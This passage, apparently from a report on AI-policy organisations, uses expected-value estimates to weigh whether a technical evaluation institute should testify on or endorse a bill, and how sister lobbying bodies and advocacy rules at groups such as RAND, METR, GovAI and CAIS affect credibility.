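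If the bill, like the rule in the earlier example, had a 55 per cent chance of doing good and a 45 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its passage would be worth only 10 units, and the institute should keep quiet. Testimony becomes worthwhile once the institute is more than 65 per cent sure that the bill would do good. With the original 3-point effect, endorsement would not be worthwhile even if the institute were certain.

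The effect of endorsing is the most important number and one of the hardest to estimate. The lobbying experiments described earlier gave conflicting results, and none tested an endorsement from a technical evaluator. A reasonable range might be 0 to 8 points, which would make endorsement worth about −3 to +5 units.

The institute can narrow this range before deciding. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its endorsement would add only 1.75 points, because the votes are settled, and a 20 per cent chance that it would add 8, because a key negotiator is waiting to hear from evaluators. The average is still 3 points, so without more information the institute should testify, for a gain of 1.4. If the institute could find out which is true with a few phone calls, it would endorse in the second case and testify in the first, for an average gain of (0.2 × 4.7) + (0.8 × 1.4) = 2.06.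 The calls would therefore add 0.66 units, nearly half the gain from testifying.

The calculation also shows why it matters who bears the harm from mistakes. An institute that counted the bill's benefit and the damage to its own credibility, but ignored polarisation and lock-in, would value an endorsement at 3 − 2 = +1. It might then endorse the bill in good faith and leave everyone slightly worse off.

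If the decision is close, testifying first keeps more options open. The institute can still endorse the bill later if the vote turns out to depend on it, but withdrawing an endorsement would not restore its reputation for neutrality.

### Ways to divide the work

An institute that wants the bill to pass could also leave the endorsement to a separate lobbying body, its staff acting as individuals, a coalition or independent advocates. Each option protects the institute's credibility only if people believe the institute is not behind the campaign.

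A separate lobbying body can hire people with political skills that researchers lack. The Center for AI Safety (2025), a research charity, has a sister organisation called the CAIS Action Fund, which is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. *Action Fund Team* lists Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, as the fund's executive director. The charity describes its purpose as reducing large-scale risks to society from AI, whereas the Action Fund talks about national security and keeping America ahead, which persuade Washington policymakers more easily.

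The charity and the Action Fund divide their work less neatly than their legal forms suggest. According to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, which draws on tax filings, the Action Fund began in 2023 with two employees, and its main programmes included research and conferences as well as lobbying. Someone who hears about its research could easily confuse it with the charity.

Researchers can instead speak for themselves while their employer takes no position. The Manhattan Institute's *Research Integrity* explains that the think tank has no institutional position on any policy and that its scholars' conclusions are their own. This protects the scholars' independence, but people still regard the Manhattan Institute as conservative. A small institute would find it even harder to separate itself from its director's opinions, since the director may be the only employee legislators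 know.

People may also suspect that an employee's personal action serves the employer's interests. OpenAI says it is staying out of elections, while its president, Greg Brockman, gives large sums to a pro-industry election group in a personal capacity. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that this distances OpenAI from the donations. An evaluator's staff would face the same suspicion on a smaller scale.

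Joint statements spread the risk, because opponents are less likely to single out one signatory among thirty. But they also reduce each organisation's influence over the wording, and the thirtieth signature adds little to the chance that a bill will pass. The National Foundation for Infectious Diseases, a charity that often receives requests to sign letters about pending bills, has a written procedure in which staff check whether each letter fits its mission, complies with charity law and is consistent with letters it has already signed. The last check helps any organisation that joins coalitions avoid supporting two incompatible bills.

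Handing research to independent advocates separates research from advocacy most completely, because the advocates have their own staff, funders and reputation. The institute could publish its findings and a model definition of which AI systems the law should cover, then answer questions from both sides. But it cannot control what advocates do with its work. If they exaggerate a result, the institute needs to correct them publicly, even when this helps the bill's opponents, because correcting only the opponents' mistakes would make it part of the campaign.

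### What organisations promise

RAND has the clearest rule of the larger organisations in AI policy. It states that it does "not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes," so that leaders can trust its work. RAND's *Congressional Resources* describes an office that arranges briefings and meetings between its researchers and the federal government. *Research Integrity* adds that staff must disclose conflicts of interest and that RAND publishes its recommendations as well as its findings. RAND evidently does not regard recommending a policy in a report as advocacy, although the scale of engagement set out at the beginning classes it as such.

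The MOST Policy Initiative, which gives scientific advice to Missouri legislators, has a stricter rule. It provides information and testimony when lawmakers ask, and publishes documents that take no position on proposed legislation. The senator's institute could adopt this rule almost word for word, but it would then have to refuse to endorse the bill even if its endorsement were likely to decide the vote.

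GovAI, a research centre on AI governance that began in Oxford, defines its role more loosely. It aims to help governments and companies make better decisions through research and guidance, and it lists former staff who have moved into government and leading AI companies. Its rules focus on conflicts of interest. Under an earlier policy, GovAI refused donations from for-profit organisations and asked people with a conflict to withdraw from the decisions it affected. These rules help keep money and friendships from influencing its research, but they don't settle whether GovAI should support a bill.

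METR also uses most of its formal safeguards to protect its independence. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones. It does sometimes recommend policies. In March 2025 it sent the White House science office suggested priorities for the Trump administration's AI plan. An organisation can make such recommendations without endorsing a bill or favouring a party, but doing so goes beyond publishing measurements.

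### Whether outsiders accept the separation

Even people who are not hostile to an organisation can misunderstand its role. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had not claimed to audit AI companies or provide meaningful oversight of them. Outsiders had assumed that an organisation testing a company's models was also holding the company to account. An institute that gives technical advice on a bill should expect some people to assume it supports the bill, and should correct them early.

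Hostile critics pay more attention to people and money than to legal structure. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups, includes the Action Fund's praise for California's SB 1047 in its entry on the Center for AI Safety. The entry describes the two as separate organisations, but readers looking for the charity's positions will still find the lobbyists' statement there. This is almost unavoidable when the two share a name.

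RAND's rule against advocacy did not protect it from political scrutiny after it helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded a detailed account of RAND's role and the names of everyone involved. He noted in his letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony to Congress. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

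Cruz's openly partisan letter treated the order as a plan to control speech and wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies. But a less hostile reader could also wonder why an organisation that does not advocate for specific policies had supplied them to the White House. An AI researcher told Politico, as quoted by Liberty Nation, that RAND had gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation" by proposing key provisions itself. RAND could have made this criticism harder to sustain by publishing its drafts and offering the same help to Republicans in Congress.

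Lending staff to the government can cause similar trouble years later. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Ben Buchanan worked in the Biden White House while Georgetown University paid his salary and the government reimbursed the university. Critics connected his work to his research centre's funder, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

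These cases probably make separation look less effective than it is, because officials who accept the separation have no reason to write to complain. Nobody has measured how often legislators distinguish between a research organisation and its lobbying arm.

In the worked example, if a sister body endorsed the bill and the loss of credibility halved because legislators accepted the separation, the endorsement would be worth 3 − 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.7 units. The institute could also testify itself, adding up to 1.4 units. But if legislators saw the two organisations as one, the endorsement would again be worth −0.3 units, the testimony would lose some of its value, and the institute would still have to pay for a second organisation.
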